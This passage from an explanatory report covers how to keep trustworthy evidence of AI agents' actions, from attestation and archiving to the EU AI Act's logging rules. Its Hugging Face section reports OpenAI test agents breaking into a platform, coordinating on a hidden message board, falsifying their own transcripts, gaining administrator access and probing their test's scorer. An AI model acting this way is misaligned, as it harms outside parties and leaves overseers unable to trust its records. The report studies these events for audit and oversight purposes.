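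Human auditors check such claims today. CCTI describes human auditing as too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. But for a single dispute over 36,000 euros, sending somebody to count the parts is quick and cheap.

### Calls whose effect is uncertain

Suppose the buyer's gateway sends the order and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The buyer knows that it tried to place an order, but not whether the supplier accepted it. Schrock separates the possibilities:

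| State | What the evidence shows for the parts order |
|---|---|
| Invoked | The gateway began to send the order, or may have done so |
| Executed | The supplier accepted the order |
| Failed | The supplier refused the order or never acted on it |
| Indeterminate | The order may have gone through, but nothing proves it either way |
| Reconciled | Later evidence from the supplier's system has settled the uncertainty |

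A missing reply leaves the order's status indeterminate, not failed. If the agent placed the order again and the supplier accepted both, the buyer would owe 80,000 euros for 8,000 parts. Schrock requires the gateway to record its intention before it sends anything, so that after a crash the record still shows that the order may have gone out. The gateway can then look up the order number in the supplier's system instead of ordering again.

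This works well between companies that trust each other's records. In a dispute, the supplier's order system contains only the supplier's version of events, so the bank's and carrier's records matter more.

If the companies agree to correct the mistake by having the buyer return 3,600 parts, Schrock treats the return as a new action with its own approval and record. The original record stays unchanged. Opening a dispute doesn't change that record either, and doesn't show that either side is right.

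### The reason for the action

If the tool multiplied the quantity by ten, the explanation is in its code. A number that came from the language model is much harder to explain. The reviewer would need the prompt, the documents the agent had read and any reasoning the model wrote before answering. That reasoning is useful, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

The reviewer can get better evidence from an experiment. For example, they could run the model 20 times with the original documents and 20 times with a suspicious web page removed. If it orders 4,000 parts in 18 runs with the page and in only one without it, the page is the likely cause. The experiment requires the stored inputs and access to the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn. A contract for large orders could therefore require the provider to keep the model available for testing for a fixed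 period.

### Evidence that has outlived its keys

If a dispute arises after three weeks, the Verifier probably still has everything needed to repeat the appraisal. After three years, the signature on the Evidence might still verify, but most of the information needed to interpret it might be gone.

| What has lapsed | What the reviewer can no longer tell | What to archive on the day |
|---|---|---|
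| Certificate for the chip's key | Whether the certificate was valid at the time | All certificates in the chain and that day's revocation list |
| Reference Values | Which software the hashes stood for | The signed values and a copy of the software |
| Appraisal policy | Why the result was affirming | The policy and the Verifier's version |
| Signature or hash method | Whether somebody forged the Evidence later | A timestamp, renewed with a newer method before the old one becomes insecure |

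Such information can disappear quickly, as the minimum firmware versions did from AMD's notice on BreakFAST.

The Verifier should hash the whole archive and register the hash in a transparency log on the day of the order. Otherwise, somebody could later write a policy that supports one side. The signer chooses the time in the record itself, so Sahu recommends a timestamp from an outside service. The timestamp shows that the record existed by that time, but not when it was created.

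When a key is revoked after an action, the reviewer needs to know whether it was already compromised at the time of the action. Under Schrock's architecture, a revocation takes effect from a stated time and does not undo earlier events. Suppose the chip maker revokes the key of the buyer's machine a month after the order. If the key was stolen only then, the archive is still good evidence, because the thief cannot insert new Evidence into a log from the previous month. If the key was stolen before the order, the old Evidence has lost most of its value, even though the certificate was valid at the time.

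The record format also affects how easy an old record is to check. In Sahu's format, each record includes a hash of the previous record, computed from the text exactly as the software wrote it. If nobody has reformatted the files, a reviewer can therefore check the links years later without knowing the rules for arranging the fields. Checking the signatures still requires those rules.

### The Hugging Face investigation

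The disputed order involves one agent and a few records, but the same problems grow with scale, as the investigation of a July 2026 incident shows. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents which OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up themselves. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

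At first, Hugging Face could see only its own side of the breach. It blamed an autonomous AI agent system, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

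The two investigations used different records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of its own records.

| Records | Supplied by | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 actions over five days | Hugging Face, from its platform logs and from agent logs it recovered on an outside machine | Only what it could recover; some encrypted content remained unread |
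| 1.2 million message-board entries, which made up the 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI | Messages on other channels; possible deletions before OpenAI made the copy |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | Missing passages, some false entries and no times for individual actions |
| Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI | Their impressions of events at their own company |

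Everything in METR's investigation came from OpenAI, the company under investigation. The team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could request data but not search the company's systems. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about wording and redaction.

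OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were also in the first set. The team then revised its report substantially. Any reviewer who depends on one party for records should ask how that party selected them.

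The team tested whether its transcripts were complete by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent actions that had produced them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but contained only a little over 90% of the activity itself. If the second figure applies to the messages, the transcripts are missing the actions that produced up to 7,000 of them.

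Some transcripts were also false. Agents had found ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and the team found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples were small, obvious tests, but the team could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. The missing times were a less serious problem. The team estimated when each action happened and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

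Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. So the team delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes; one wrote a summary that did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The team noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. In a commercial dispute, the reviewer should use a model from a different company than the one under investigation and check a random sample by hand.

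The two investigations also reached different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face, which had records of the actions, inferred that "the agent" wanted to steal the answers to its test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many were already convinced their tasks were impossible, so stolen answers would have been little use to them. The second account seems better supported because it draws on what the agents wrote at the time. Hugging Face's account also refers to a single agent, while METR found hundreds.

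### Responsibility among many agents

One agent on the message board acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Other agents passed its tasks on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 15% and 50%.

Wijk and colleagues reconstructed these connections by matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them. Signed delegation would make this easier. Each assignment would include the identity of the agent that issued it, the hash of the assignment it came from and the recipient's permissions, so a reviewer could follow a task back to its start. This would work for a chain such as buyer, freight broker and carrier, where the companies can refuse unsigned assignments, but it would not have worked for agents that were communicating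 without permission and had no reason to follow the rules.

Schrock proposes that every action have exactly one "consequence owner", the system responsible for carrying it out and recording the result. In the parts order, this could be the buyer's gateway. Naming it in advance would prevent each company from assuming the other had kept the record, but it would not determine who pays.

Identifying the company responsible for the attack was simpler, because OpenAI ran all the agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's own technical report says that it missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Better records would not have helped unless somebody had responded to them. Schneier asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The agents' reasoning shows what they were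 trying to do, but a court would have to decide how far it is evidence of the company's intent.

METR regards such a short investigation as only a first step. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI (2026) also had the security company CrowdStrike help validate its understanding of what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

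### What attestation would have shown

Most of the agents would probably have passed attestation when they started. They ran models OpenAI had selected for the test, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the company had deliberately switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. A Verifier using OpenAI's Reference Values would have found no mismatch. A stricter Verifier might have flagged the missing filters, but it could not have predicted the attack.

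Hugging Face might have identified the attackers sooner if the agents had presented a certificate and Evidence, since these could have named OpenAI. But the agents worked through another party's machine and had strong reason not to identify themselves. Hugging Face could refuse callers without Evidence on its internal systems, but it could hardly do so on a public website.

Attestation would have been most useful for the transcripts, which the agents falsified by replacing part of the software that carried out their commands. A measurement taken only at start-up would have missed this, but repeated measurements of that software could have revealed it. METR could also have compared the transcripts with signed records from a separate gateway.

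The gateway would have to be out of the agents' reach. According to OpenAI, the agents had gained administrator access to the system behind the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the messages the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the board significantly, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the messages to an outside log every hour, the team could have checked whether anybody had changed earlier entries.

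### Complete records against privacy and trade secrets

The most informative record of an agent's work contains its prompts, documents, reasoning and every message it sent. It may also contain customers' names, prices, passwords and details of unpublished products. Because companies keep action records for a long time and show them to outsiders, Sahu advises them to record identifiers, counts and hashes instead of the content.

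Recording only a hash protects privacy, but a reviewer cannot learn from it why the agent chose 4,000 parts. Somebody has to keep the original text, at least for a limited time. For the parts order, both companies could put only hashes in their shared records and store encrypted originals with an independent custodian. The custodian would release them to a reviewer if either company opened a dispute before an agreed date. The companies would have to trust the custodian not to lose the texts or disclose them early.

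In another approach, METR's investigators read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but to protect its trade secrets, OpenAI limited the published version to 30 and asked for paraphrases of others. The investigators saw enough to form a view, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

Personal data is also a problem because a transparency log never deletes anything. If the log contains only a hash of the record combined with a random number, the company can later delete the record and the number, and the remaining hash reveals practically nothing. But this also destroys the company's proof, so it should delete personal details as early as it can and keep the quantity, price and signatures for as long as either side could bring a claim.

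### What the EU AI Act requires

The law settles only part of this. *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as employment and some safety components in regulated products. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor a system after its release, and monitor its operation.

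Article 19 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, sets a different period. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applies yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

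| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

Purchasing ordinary parts is unlikely to count as high-risk, so these rules would probably not require either company to log the disputed order. Even if they did, they would not guarantee good evidence, because, as Sahu observes, the Act does not prescribe a common record format that protects against tampering. A text file that an administrator can edit might satisfy the duty to keep logs without helping a reviewer who distrusts that administrator.

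The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep any data it needs to check their compliance. This power covers only some systems, mainly those whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. The Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so the supplier could not count on obtaining it for a commercial dispute.

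The two companies should therefore agree in their contract on what to record and how long to keep it. The minimum period for keeping logs, six months, is long enough for a dispute that arises after three weeks, but it is a poor default even for a company that only wants to satisfy the regulator. The AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may have nothing left to defend itself with.
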